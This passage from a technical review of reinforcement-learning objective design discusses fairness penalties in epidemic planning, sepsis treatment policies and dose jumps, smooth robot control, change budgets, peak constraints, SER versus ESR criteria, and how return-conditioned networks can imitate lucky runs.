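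Their basic cost includes lost economic output and the cost of the measures. An infection in the upper-income region counts three times as much as one in the lower-income region, because the model assigns its residents three times the output. The researchers then add a penalty for unfairness:

$$U=\max_{j,k}\left[(I_j+D_j)-(I_k+D_k)\right].$$

$I_j$ is the share of region *j*'s population that is infected and $D_j$ is the share that has died, so *U* is the largest gap between any two regions.

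Without the penalty, the policy gave the upper-income region priority for vaccines, even though the model's death rate for infected people was two-thirds higher in the lower-income region. As the penalty increased, vaccines shifted towards the lower-income region. A small penalty improved fairness by 20% at virtually no extra cost. The fairer policy was also available without the penalty, but choosing it would not have lowered the basic cost.

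Jia and colleagues describe the new objective as a measure of economic disparity, but it is a proxy that counts everyone who is infected or dead as unemployed. Jobs lost to a lockdown do not enter *U*, so closing workplaces mainly in the poorest region would not count as unfair. The gap can also shrink because better-off people become sicker. Infection rates of 7% in every region give a gap of zero, while rates of 2% and 6% give a gap of four percentage points, even though infection is lower in every region. The basic cost discourages this, but how strongly depends on its weights.

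### What separate objectives solve

Multi-objective methods address misweighting, though not all misspecification, by letting people see the options before they fix the weights. They would also help with the insulin problem, because a patient and a doctor could look at the same set of treatments and discuss how much they would give up for extra safety.

Misweighting did less harm than the other faults in Pan and colleagues' experiments. As networks grew, it lowered the true reward in one of four cases, compared with four of five for the others. Nine hand-made examples are too few to establish a general rule, and the Riverraid result with longer training weakens the contrast. Still, even a planner free to choose any weights on infections and restrictions could not, in general, have used them to represent political cost.

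Optimising several objectives can remove policies that a planner would want after noticing that an objective was missing. Suppose one policy leads to 7,000 admissions and 6 million lost contacts, and a much fairer one leads to 7,050 and 6.02 million. The first dominates the second, so an algorithm that keeps only undominated policies discards the fairer one. If the planner later wants a fair policy, the coverage set may not contain one.

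Listing objectives separately makes omissions easier to spot than combining them into a single score. Someone who reads a list containing only "admissions" and "lost contacts" can ask why fairness is missing. But somebody still has to name the concern and find a way to measure it.

### How experts write rewards

Designers often discover what they have left out by watching a policy misbehave. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined ten publications on self-driving cars and wrote to their authors. All eight groups that described their process had started with a weighted sum and adjusted the weights or the quantities in it until the car drove satisfactorily. Only one of the ten publications fully described its reward, discount factor, stopping conditions and time step. Without those details, an outsider cannot work out which behavior the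 training objective favored.

Knox and colleagues knew of no research into the consequences of this trial and error. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied them in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. They found that designers can overfit a reward to one learning algorithm, so that it works less well with another. They also found that experts tended to judge how good each action was in each situation, although the algorithm maximises the total reward. A small bonus that looks harmless in one step can dominate that total if a policy collects it thousands of times.

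In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed treating a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, interpreted in light of the situations the designer had in mind. In a new situation, their agent allows for several possible goals and avoids risks. The same reasoning could apply to a desired return. If a planner asks for 7,000 admissions while thinking of a steadily declining epidemic, the request is weak evidence that they would accept a new wave in the final weeks.

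More recent work gives designers ways to check a reward against people's judgements. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) covers both tuning rewards and learning them. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) measures how well a reward agrees with a person's preferences between sets of trajectories. It warns that the result may mislead designers if the stated preferences do not reflect the person's true beliefs. Even honest preferences could omit a concern that the trajectories do not show. For example, if the trajectories show admissions only for the whole population, a planner who cares about fairness cannot tell which one is fairer.

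## Abrupt changes, oscillation and short peaks

Even when every concern has an objective, harm can depend on the sequence of a policy's actions. A patient who receives 0.4 units of a drug every hour for four hours gets the same total as one who receives hourly doses of 0.8, 0, 0.8 and 0 units, but the second schedule could make blood pressure swing dangerously.

### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. When blood pressure falls too low, doctors give intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) presented a policy that had learned from hospital records how much of each to give.

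The researchers divided each patient's record into four-hour periods and assigned each period to one of 750 states. The 25 actions combined five levels of fluid with five levels of vasopressor. The researchers estimated from the records how often each action led from one state to another, then calculated the policy with the highest expected return. The reward was +100 if a patient survived for 90 days and −100 if the patient died, so a policy under which 30% of patients die has a return of about 40. The reward did not depend on the patient's blood pressure during treatment.

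In *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Jeter, Josef and colleagues rebuilt the method with hourly steps and 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments. About 40% of them had died, and the best learned policy had an estimated return equivalent to 30% mortality. They then plotted the policy's recommendations for one patient hour by hour. Between hours 20 and 35, the patient's blood pressure was below the recommended minimum of 65 mmHg for much of the time, but the policy recommended no treatment.

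They blame this partly on how the method estimates returns from past records, which gives little weight to patients whom the policy would have treated very differently from their doctors. They also blame the reward, which depends only on survival. Fluids and vasopressors correct low blood pressure within hours without curing the underlying infection, so this reward gives the policy little incentive to learn when to use them. The chart covers one patient and a reconstruction of the policy, so it is only indirect evidence about the original. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, responded with further details of their method.

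Averaging over four-hour periods can also hide a crisis, even from someone who inspects the trajectory. Hourly blood pressures of 80, 80, 45 and 80 average 71, which looks safe. Jeter and colleagues point out that if a doctor restored the pressure with a vasopressor during that period, the summary would show normal pressure together with the drug. The policy could then learn to give vasopressors to patients with normal blood pressure. Researchers were still studying the choice of step length in 2025 (*Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*).

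### Sudden changes of dose

Norepinephrine, a common vasopressor, has a half-life of seconds to minutes, so dose changes take effect quickly. Doctors normally adjust the dose gradually because a sudden cut can make blood pressure collapse, and a sudden increase can cause high blood pressure or an irregular heartbeat.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2020), Jia, Burden and colleagues at the University of York looked for abrupt dose changes in a policy they had trained by adapting an earlier method from the AI Clinician's developers. The reward depended on survival and on changes in organ failure and blood lactate at every step. For each of 2,160 test patients, they measured the largest change between consecutive vasopressor doses. The largest possible change was between zero and the top dose level, whose median is 0.786 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Doctors usually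 consider anything over 0.5 high.

| Policy | Patients with the biggest jump | Share of time on vasopressors | Estimated return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctors' actual treatment | 57 (2.6%) | 15% | 7.16 |
| Learned | 756 (35%) | 38% | 10.9 |
| Learned, then modified | 170 (7.9%) | 24% | 8.07 |

The learned policy had the highest estimated return, but its recommendations contained the jump for 13 times as many patients as the doctors' treatment did. To reduce this, the researchers made two modifications. They gave the network the latest change in dose as an extra input, and they added a penalty to the error that training minimises:

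$$\lambda\max\left(|\Delta|-0.75,\ 0\right),$$

where Δ is the recommended dose minus the previous one and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The number of patients with the jump fell by 77.5%.

It is unclear how much of this was due to the penalty, because the researchers made both modifications at once. As written, the penalty depends on the network only through which dose ranks highest. Small adjustments to the network usually don't change which dose that is, so the penalty gives training little guidance, and the new input may account for much of the effect. The threshold also misses jumps from the second-lowest level, with a median of 0.04, to the top. That change is 0.746, just small enough to avoid the penalty and be left out of the table's count.

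The modified policy kept only about a quarter of the learned policy's estimated gain over the doctors, so someone choosing by estimated return would pick the learned policy, which makes more jumps. But that estimate is a poor guide to how the jumps would affect patients, because the researchers calculated it with a model fitted to the records, and doctors made such jumps so rarely that the records contain little evidence about their consequences.

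*Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021) reports a formal safety analysis of the same policy. A team of safety engineers, machine learning engineers and an intensive care consultant considered how giving a vasopressor could go wrong, such as through omission, delay or error. They listed a sudden change in dose separately from a wrong dose because it involves two consecutive doses, each of which may be reasonable on its own. They found 19 possible causes, including a kinked line, a failed pump and a doctor who trusts a bad recommendation too readily. In their proposed workflow, the doctor therefore chooses a dose before seeing the policy's recommendation, and then makes the final decision.

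The analysis led to a requirement that sudden changes in the recommended dose be close to clinicians' practice. Jia and colleagues judge that the modified policy meets this requirement. That seems generous, since 8% of patients still had a large jump in dose, compared with 3% under the doctors' treatment. Members of the York team and the AI Clinician's developers later examined the original system together in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022), which defined four clinical hazards and a set of unsafe scenarios for it.

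### How researchers assess learned treatment now

Recent studies still mostly report returns and deaths as their main results. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to decide each hour whether to add vasopressin for patients already on norepinephrine. In records from other hospitals, it recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients, while doctors had given it to 31%. Patients whose treatment matched the recommendations had 19% lower odds of dying in hospital. The policy decides only when to start the drug, so it cannot make the dose swing up and down.

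Yan and Shen (2025) limit a safety cost based on medical knowledge of which physiological conditions are safe. They report 78% lower estimated mortality and 51% higher reward than under doctors' decisions. Neither figure measures how much the dose changes from one step to the next.

Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, also tested what doctors do with the advice. On the records of 6,928 patients, their system improved on the original treatment overall but did significantly worse in complex cases. They then gave 228 critical care physicians six complex decisions. Those who saw simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the advice. Review by a doctor can evidently correct many bad recommendations, though more than four in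 ten decisions in this experiment still fell short of the best. According to the review *From Protocols to Phenotypes* (September 2026), most AI models for intensive care have not got past development or validation.

### Jitter in robots

Robot controllers make decisions many times a second, so they have many opportunities to oscillate. Rapid changes in the control signal waste power, overheat motors and can break hardware.

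*Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020) reproduced the problem in a very simple task. The agent sees the gap between its position and a goal, and the best action is to move by exactly that amount. But agents learned to push hard in one direction or the other, so they kept oscillating around the goal. The researchers suspect that agents learn this behavior early in training and cannot unlearn it.

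Their remedy, Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness (CAPS), adds two penalties to the quantity *J* that training maximises:

$$J-\lambda_T\lVert\pi(s_t)-\pi(s_{t+1})\rVert-\lambda_S\lVert\pi(s_t)-\pi(\bar s_t)\rVert.$$

The first penalty compares the actions in consecutive states. The second compares the action in a state with the action in a slightly altered copy of that state, $\bar s_t$, so that small measurement errors do not cause large reactions. The two λ values set the strengths of the penalties. Neither penalty requires changing the reward, because both depend only on the policy's actions.

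The researchers also needed a measure of jitter. They split the control signal into *n* frequencies and averaged these, giving more weight to the stronger ones:

$$Sm=\frac{2}{n f_s}\sum_{i=1}^{n}M_i f_i.$$

Here $M_i$ is the strength of frequency $f_i$, and $f_s$ is the number of times the controller acts per second. A higher score means more rapid oscillation.

CAPS lowered the average jitter score in all 16 combinations of four learning algorithms and four simulated tasks. In a spacecraft landing task, one algorithm's average return was almost the same without the CAPS penalties (271) as with them (270), but its jitter score fell from 37.9 to 16.7 (in thousandths). In a pendulum balancing task, however, three of the four algorithms had lower returns with CAPS because the smoother agents took longer to reach the goal.

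The researchers then flew a real quadrotor drone to compare CAPS with a conventional controller and with Neuroflight, an earlier neural network controller. The tracking error is the difference between the rotation speed the pilot requests and the drone's actual rotation speed.

| Controller | Tracking error (degrees per second) | Current (amps) | Jitter score (thousandths) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
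| Conventional | 5.01 | 8.07 | 0.40 |
| Neuroflight | 5.19 | 22.87 | 4.30 |
| CAPS, consecutive states only | 7.82 | 7.59 | 1.10 |
| CAPS, similar states only | 14.85 | 4.59 | 0.37 |
| CAPS, both penalties | 9.28 | 4.86 | 0.16 |

Neuroflight followed the pilot almost as accurately as the conventional controller but drew nearly three times as much current. Its designers had written an elaborate reward to encourage smooth control in simulation, but the controller still jittered on the real drone. CAPS used almost 80% less current than Neuroflight, but its tracking error was almost 80% higher. Mysore and colleagues consider this error acceptable for flight. The comparison favors Neuroflight in one respect, because its figures come from the best controller its developers had trained, while the CAPS figures are averages over ten training runs that all produced a flyable drone.

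Filtering the controller's output did not give the same result. When Mysore and colleagues tried this on the simple task, two filters caused slight overshooting and oscillation, and a third made the controller lose control completely. The network had learned how the system responds to its actions, and the filter changed that response. When the filter was in place during training, the agent failed to learn unless it had a record of past states, and even then the method worked on simple tasks but not on the drone.

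Mysore and colleagues also found that networks were more prone to jitter when they could act much faster than the system could respond, so making decisions less often may help. *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) builds on CAPS with a penalty based on gradients. CAPS is worth refining because its penalty on every change also discourages a steady, purposeful increase.

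### Limits on how often restrictions change

In the 2024 version of their Belgian study, Reymond and colleagues argue that a government that changed its epidemic rules every week would soon lose public support. They therefore give each policy separate budgets for work, school and leisure, each allowing two to five changes over the 17 weeks. They chose this range because the Belgian government changed its restrictions about that often in the summer of 2020.

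The budget is part of the simulator. The policy receives its remaining budgets and the current restrictions as inputs, and any change larger than a small threshold uses one unit of the relevant budget. When a budget runs out, that restriction stays fixed until the end. The table compares policies trained on admissions with different budgets.

| Changes allowed per measure | Hypervolume (higher is better) | Average gap to best known front (lower is better) |
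| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 158.4 | 0.033 |
| 3 | 158.7 | 0.032 |
| 4 | 160.6 | 0.028 |
| 5 | 163.1 | 0.022 |
| No limit | 159.5 | 0.036 |
| Fixed restrictions | 140.5 | 0.073 |

Larger budgets gave better coverage sets. The benefit was greatest among fairly permissive policies, which have to time their changes around the peak of the epidemic. Among policies with about 80,000 admissions, those with small budgets could not relax restrictions after the peak, whereas the one with no limit had removed them all by the end of the wave. The budget made little difference at the extremes of the front, because a policy that keeps everything open never needs to change.

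More surprisingly, policies with no limit did worse than those with a budget of four or five changes. A policy with no limit can do everything that a policy with a budget can, so the problem must lie in the training. To explore, the algorithm adds random noise to each week's action. A policy with no limit therefore rarely keeps the same restrictions for 17 weeks in a row, and the algorithm did not learn the most extreme policies. A budget makes it easy to keep the same restrictions, because they cannot change once it is used up. The results without a limit also varied much more between training runs, so the size of the disadvantage is uncertain.

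A budget limits the number of changes but not their size. A policy can still reopen every workplace in a single week, although the simulator models people as adjusting gradually. If each of three measures can change five times, at least one measure could still change in 15 of the 17 weeks. A policy that uses its last change to reopen cannot close again if infections rise, so a budget could make reopening too early more harmful. A real government would presumably break the budget then, but the scores are calculated as if it would not.

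Frequent changes are not always a fault. In an on-off lockdown, a government alternates strict and open periods on purpose. Suppose infections grow by half in an open week and halve in a strict one. Infections then fall by a quarter every two weeks (1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75), and people can work normally half the time. Alternating weekly for 17 weeks takes 16 changes, which exceeds even the largest Belgian budget. The public might still find a fixed timetable easier to follow than five changes at unpredictable times. A planner who is open to this option should limit departures from an announced schedule instead of the number of changes.

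### Why a limit on the total allows a peak

A hospital with 100 beds has 1,000 bed-weeks available over a ten-week epidemic. One policy leads to 50 patients a week for eight weeks and 200 a week for the other two. The total of 800 bed-weeks is within the limit, but in each of those two weeks 100 patients have no bed, because beds left empty in a quiet week cannot be saved for a later one.

If $c_t$ is the number of patients who need a bed in week *t*, the planner can limit either the total or every week:

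$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{h-1}c_t\right]\le 1000\qquad\text{or}\qquad c_t\le 100\ \text{ for every } t.$$

A limit on the total is easier to enforce. Training can penalize each bed-week and raise the penalty until the average total is low enough, which adds only one number to tune. But no reasonable limit on the total can rule out the peak. To guarantee that no week exceeds 100 patients, the planner would have to limit the total to 100, because all the patients could arrive in the same week. That limit would also rule out a steady 50 patients a week, which the hospital could easily handle.

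A better approach is to count only the patients above capacity and require their total to be zero:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{h-1}\max\left(0,\ c_t-100\right)=0.$$

This is equivalent to the weekly limit, and it lets the planner use methods designed for totals. The policy with the peak scores 200 and fails. However, the limit on the total has to be exactly zero. If the planner relaxes it to 200 because training cannot quite reach zero, the two-week crisis becomes acceptable again.

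The planner could also make the peak an objective, as Morris and colleagues did in their epidemic model. The largest weekly demand can be written as a sum of weekly penalties if the state includes the highest demand so far. Each week's penalty is any amount by which demand exceeds that record. For the policy above, these penalties add up to 200, the height of the peak. A policy can still accept a higher peak in exchange for fewer lost contacts, so this objective doesn't guarantee that the hospital will have enough beds.

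### Penalties, hard limits and constraints at every step

Under a penalty, a policy will still allow a harm whenever avoiding it would worsen the overall score by more than the penalty does. In the hospital example, suppose that the peak leaves patients without a bed for 200 patient-weeks, and that avoiding it would require 1 million extra lost contacts. If the penalty for each patient-week is equivalent to 4,000 lost contacts, the total penalty is 800,000, so the policy allows the peak. At 6,000, the total is 1.2 million, and the policy avoids it. Penalties are easy to add and allow exceptions, which helps in sepsis treatment, where even doctors sometimes changed the dose abruptly, but they are a poor choice for something that must never happen.

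Hard limits on actions do give a guarantee, because the designer controls the policy's actions. For example, a rule could stop the vasopressor dose from changing by more than 0.2 per step. However, the policy would then respond more slowly in an emergency. With one decision every four hours, going from zero to 0.786 would take four decisions, so a patient in sudden shock would not receive the full dose until 12 hours after the first increase. The filter experiments also suggest that designers should build such a limit into training, as Reymond and colleagues did, instead of adding it to a finished policy. Even then, the limit guarantees nothing about the outcome, since a hospital can still fill up when restrictions change only twice.

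Constraints at every step can limit outcomes directly, but they are the hardest to enforce because actions take time to work. Suppose a region has 100 hospital beds, demand for them doubles every week, and new restrictions take two weeks to have any effect. If a planner acts when 50 beds are full, demand will reach 200 before it stops rising. To keep demand within 100, the planner has to act when only 25 beds are full, and the public has to accept restrictions a week earlier.

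Such a constraint therefore needs a model that can predict which actions will still be safe in two weeks. It also needs a fallback for when the limit can't be met. If 60 beds are already full when the policy takes over, demand will reach 240 whatever the policy does, and the rule "never exceed 100" doesn't help it choose an action. The planner has to decide in advance what matters most in that situation, such as keeping the overload as short as possible or finding more beds.

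## Average scores, lucky runs and single executions

A policy's score is normally its average return over many executions, but a country goes through an epidemic only once. When chance affects the outcome, the totals of that one execution can be far from the average, even if the average is exactly what the decision maker asked for.

As an extreme example based on the 2024 figures from Reymond and colleagues, suppose a government tosses a coin on 4 May. On heads, it follows a strict policy that results in 3,811 hospital admissions and 1,000 lost contacts per person. On tails, it imposes no restrictions, which results in about 150,000 admissions and no lost contacts. The average is about 76,900 admissions and 500 lost contacts per person, but no single execution comes close to either figure.

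### Two ways of averaging

A planner can apply a utility function *u* either after averaging the returns or before:

$$\text{SER}=u\left(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G}]\right),\qquad \text{ESR}=\mathbb{E}\left[u(\mathbf{G})\right].$$

**G** is the return of one execution. Scalarised expected returns (SER) is the utility of the average return, while expected scalarised returns (ESR) is the average utility of individual executions. The table shows both for the coin toss, using the planner's earlier utility, −(admissions² + contacts²), with admissions in tens of thousands and lost contacts in hundreds per person.

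| Policy | Average admissions | Average lost contacts | Utility of the average (SER) | Average utility (ESR) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict | 3,811 | 1,000 | −100 | −100 |
| No restrictions | 150,000 | 0 | −225 | −225 |
| Coin toss | 76,900 | 500 | −84 | −163 |

The coin toss is the best of the three policies under SER because its average is a moderate compromise. It is much worse than the strict policy under ESR because every execution is extreme.

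The two criteria always agree when the utility is a weighted sum. When each additional unit of harm is worse than the last, as here, SER scores a policy at least as high as ESR does. With a threshold, either criterion can give the higher score. If hospitals can cope with 80,000 admissions, the average of the coin toss is within the limit, but half of its executions are far above it. If the limit is 50,000, the average is above it, but half of the executions are within it.

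*AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which SER and ESR lead to different policies. The utility is the sum of the logarithms of two totals, which rewards balance. Totals of (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9) for the three available actions reproduce the example's scores. Choosing the first action half the time and the third action the other half gives average totals of (5, 5), so this mixture scores highest under SER. The middle action scores highest under ESR because it is the only one that gives balanced totals every time.

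The right criterion depends on how often someone will use the policy. Mertens and colleagues give the example of a company that edits many videos every day and cares about its average power use and speed. A patient who undergoes a treatment once cares about the outcome of that treatment. *Multi-Objective Categorical Deep Q-Networks* (Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues, 2025) recommends ESR for irreversible decisions too, such as unrecoverable government spending.

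ESR is still an average, so a policy that scores well on it can have unacceptable executions. Suppose one policy always has a utility of −100, and another has −80 in 95% of executions and a disastrous −400 in the rest. The second has the higher average utility, −96. A planner who would never accept a 5% risk of disaster needs a utility that penalises disasters more heavily, or a separate limit on their probability.

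### Mixtures of policies

The coin toss is a stochastic mixture policy. A random draw at the start of each execution selects one of several ordinary policies, which then runs to the end. If the draw selects the first of two policies with probability *p*, the average return is

$$\mathbf{V}=p\,\mathbf{V}^{\pi_1}+(1-p)\,\mathbf{V}^{\pi_2}.$$

A planner can change *p* to reach any average on the line between the two policies' averages. For the video company, whose averages settle within days, a mixture may be the best choice.

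A mixture of epidemic policies can achieve a desired return on average without achieving it in any single execution. If the planner asks for 50,000 admissions and 684 lost contacts per person, choosing the strict policy with probability 68.4% gives exactly that average, but every execution misses the admissions target by at least 46,000.

Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé (2022), in *Pareto Conditioned Networks*, exclude random policies for this kind of reason. The manager of a hydroelectric plant would not want a policy that might drain the reservoir completely, even if it was optimal on average, because of the consequences for nearby towns. For the Belgian epidemic, Reymond and colleagues argue that policies must be deterministic because the public needs to know about measures in advance. That is a weaker objection to a mixture, since a government could make the draw early and announce the result,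 but the reservoir objection would still apply.

A deterministic policy removes randomness from the choice of actions, but not from the epidemic itself. According to Reymond and colleagues, chance matters most when few people are infectious, and they also mention the easing of restrictions after a strict lockdown. Luck can therefore affect the decision of when to ease restrictions.

### Which criterion the Belgian policies follow

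Reymond and colleagues conclude that ESR is the appropriate criterion because a government applies its strategy to an epidemic only once. They also note that methods that learn a whole Pareto front optimise SER, since each point on the front is an average return.

If neither the policy nor the simulator involves chance, every execution has the same return and the two criteria are equal. The Belgian policies are deterministic in execution, but the main simulator involves chance. The researchers argue that the difference should be small because their method learns from the returns of individual executions instead of estimated averages, and because training on the version of the simulator without chance produced very similar policies.

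The second reason is better, at least for an outbreak that is already large. The first is doubtful because learning from individual executions would favour high average utility only if good and bad luck influenced training equally, and the method tends to keep the lucky runs. The researchers say the method is unsuitable where chance plays a larger part, such as in controlling the start of an outbreak.

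### How Pareto Conditioned Networks work

The method treats control as a prediction problem. From past executions, a neural network learns which action somebody took in a given situation when a given return followed. Training has five steps:

1. Run random actions in the simulator several times and store the trajectories.
2. Turn each step of each trajectory into an example. The inputs are the state, the number of steps left and the return from that step to the end. The answer is the action taken.
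3. Train the network to predict the action from the inputs.
4. Pick a stored return that no other stored return dominates, raise one objective slightly, and run the network with this new target and some random variation in its actions.
5. Store the new trajectories, discard the least useful ones, and go back to step 3.

In step 4, the increase is at most one standard deviation of that objective's values among the undominated returns, so the target stays close to what the network has already achieved. In step 5, the algorithm favours trajectories whose returns are undominated or nearly so, and penalises those whose returns are close together on the plot.

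The six-week plan A from the earlier example, with restriction levels 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, would become these six training examples. The network would also receive the state of the epidemic in each week.

| Week | Weeks left | Admissions from this week on | Restrictions from this week on | Action to predict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6 | 210 | 12 | level 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 150 | 9 | level 3 |
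| 3 | 4 | 100 | 6 | level 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 60 | 4 | level 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 30 | 2 | level 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 10 | 1 | level 1 |

After training, the planner chooses a desired return $\hat{\mathbf{R}}$ and a horizon $\hat h$. The network outputs an action, the simulator returns a reward $\mathbf{r}_t$, and the program updates both inputs before the next step:

$$\hat{\mathbf{R}}\leftarrow\hat{\mathbf{R}}-\mathbf{r}_t,\qquad \hat h\leftarrow\hat h-1.$$

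A target of 210 admissions becomes 150 if there are 60 in the first week. The original version chooses from a list of actions, while the Belgian version outputs the contact levels directly.

The method makes few assumptions about the shape of the front. In its best run on Deep Sea Treasure, it found all ten Pareto-optimal solutions, including those in the concave part that weighted sums miss.

### Could good luck loosen control?

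Suppose a planner asks the network for plan A's totals, and the first week brings 40 admissions instead of 60. Subtracting those 40 from plan A's total of 210 leaves 170 for the remaining five weeks, compared with 150 in plan A. The planner would want to keep the gain and finish with 190. But the network learned to imitate runs that ended with particular totals, not to do as well as possible, so the lucky first week might lead it to choose the looser restrictions of a run in which 170 more people went to hospital.

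This is an inference from the update rule. Reymond and colleagues discuss only the opposite case, in which a reward is worse than expected. They say that one week's random variation is small enough for the network to compensate. They do not report testing how the network responds to a reward that is better than expected.

This might not happen, because the network receives the state of the epidemic as well as the target, and a lucky week usually leaves fewer people infected. Few stored runs may combine such a good state with such a poor remaining target, which would make the network's response hard to predict.

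The target might also have little effect on the network's behavior. *Offline Reinforcement Learning and Sequence Modeling for Downlink Link Adaptation* (2024) tested this in a telecoms task with a Decision Transformer, a network that also takes a desired return as an input. The researchers set targets at ten levels of the returns in the training data, with negligible effect on data speed, error rate and efficiency. They attribute this to the randomness of the task. A network like this would not loosen control after good luck, but the planner could not steer it with a desired return either.

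A direct test would run the network twice from the same state, once with 150 admissions remaining and once with 170, and compare the restrictions it outputs. The planner could also keep the remaining allowance from growing after a lucky week, though this might create targets that match no stored run.

### How closely executions matched the desired returns

In 2024, Reymond and colleagues repeated the preprint's check on returns, executing each policy ten times. The gap between expected and actual returns averaged 0.010 on a scale that puts both objectives in the same units, which corresponds to 1,441 more admissions than expected or 12 more lost contacts per person. The worst gap averaged 0.050, equivalent to about 7,200 admissions or 60 lost contacts per person.

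An extra 1,441 admissions is less than 2% of a target of 80,000 but 38% of the 3,811 admissions under the strict policies. The average covers the whole front, so it does not show whether strict policies miss their targets by this much. It also does not show how much the ten executions of one policy differ, which is what matters to a government that will get only one of them.

Some of the gap is due to the targets. The coverage set contains the best returns from all of training. The researchers explain that when several executions of one policy have different results, the set keeps those in which the epidemic happened to go better than average. They therefore expect later executions to fall slightly short of the target.

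For example, suppose a policy leads to 10,000 admissions on average, with a standard deviation of 1,000 and a bell-shaped distribution. If training runs it 100 times with the same lost contacts each time, the luckiest run will typically have about 7,500 admissions. That run dominates the other 99, so it becomes the point on the plot. A planner who selects it should expect about 2,500 more admissions than the plot shows. The Belgian gaps are mostly smaller than this relative to the totals, which supports the researchers' view that chance had a limited effect in their simulator.

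They also added a little random noise to the returns during training so that the network would depend less on exact past returns. This may stop the network from memorising individual runs, but the unlucky runs are still missing from the data.

### When the network imitates luck

Selecting lucky runs can also change which action the network selects. Suppose a cautious exit from lockdown always leads to 8,000 admissions. An early exit loses fewer contacts and leads to 6,000 admissions if the virus dies out, which has a 10% probability, and 40,000 otherwise. The early exit averages 36,600 admissions, but every past run with 6,000 used it, so a network given a target of 6,000 will select it. The lucky early exit also dominates the cautious one on both objectives, so the cautious exit disappears from the coverage set.

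This may have contributed to the early reopening in the Belgian preprint, but the simulation's fixed end date is enough to explain it. The researchers report no test that separates the two causes.

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, give the general formula. With unlimited data, a network conditioned on a return *g* chooses action *a* in state *s* with probability

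$$\pi(a\mid s,g)=\beta(a\mid s)\,\frac{P_\beta(g\mid s,a)}{P_\beta(g\mid s)},$$

where β is the policy that produced the data. The network therefore favours actions that often preceded *g*, whatever else those actions led to.

In one example, a safe action always pays 0.9 and a gamble has a 10% chance of paying 1. A network conditioned on a return of 1 always gambles and averages 0.1. Asking for 0.9 fixes this, but in another example no target works. The good action has a 90% chance of paying 1 but makes up only 10% of the data, while the bad action has a 10% chance and makes up the other 90%. Each action produced half of the past successes, so the network chooses between them with equal probability and averages 0.5, compared with 0.9 if it always chose the good action.

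They also prove a limit on how far the average result $J$ can fall short of the desired return $f$ when each reward is between 0 and 1:

$$\mathbb{E}[f]-J\le\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\right)H^2.$$

*H* is the number of steps, ε is the highest probability that a step departs from its usual result, and α is the lowest probability, over the possible starting states, that a run in the data achieves the desired return. The target must also stay consistent from step to step, which the subtraction rule ensures. With 17 steps and α = 0.1, a 1% chance of departure per step gives a limit of about 35, which guarantees nothing because the largest possible return is 17. The limit would fall below 1 only if departures were rarer than about one in 3,500 steps.

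The theorem gives no useful guarantee for the Belgian simulator, where almost every week departs at least slightly from its usual result. The method may still work there, because ε gives small, harmless departures the same weight as large ones.

Even when chance plays no part, a network needs enough past runs with the desired return. In another example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, the number of runs needed grows tenfold with every two extra steps. Methods that learn from individual steps avoid this because they can combine the good parts of different runs.

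### Conditioning on averages instead

More data does not solve the problem. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, trained a Decision Transformer on a simplified version of the number puzzle 2048, in which the agent has to build a 128 tile. The model won at most 57% of games, and using all 5 million frames of training data instead of 5% of them made no difference.

They prove that a network of this type can reliably achieve a goal only if knowing that a run achieved the goal gives no information about the luck in that run. The goal of six thousand admissions in the example above doesn't meet this condition, because knowing that a run achieved it is enough to infer that the virus died out.

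The proposed remedy, ESPER, sorts past runs into groups that reflect the agent's decisions but not its luck. A second network tries to predict what the environment will do next, and training adjusts the groups so that knowing a run's group doesn't improve the predictions. ESPER then replaces each run's return with the average for its group. In the epidemic example, it would assign a return of 36,600 to every early exit and 8,000 to every cautious exit, so a planner who asked for 8,000 would get the cautious exit. On 2048, ESPER won 81% of games, compared with 70% for a strong value-learning method.

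ESPER needs a reasonably good model of the environment, and its training can be unstable. It makes the average more reliable but doesn't show the spread around it. A policy that produces 36,600 admissions every time would have the same label as one that varies between 6,000 and 40,000 but averages 36,600.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still lists near-deterministic dynamics among the conditions return conditioning needs to find the best policy. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) is more favourable to a related method that imitates successful runs. When the measure of success matches the real goal, this method improves cautiously on the policy that produced the data, and the main risk is that it changes that policy too little.

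### Methods that learn average values

Value-based methods estimate the average return that follows each action in each state, so a single lucky run distorts their results less. But Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2020) showed in *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* that when the utility is not a weighted sum and chance affects what happens next, these methods may fail to find the best policy under SER.

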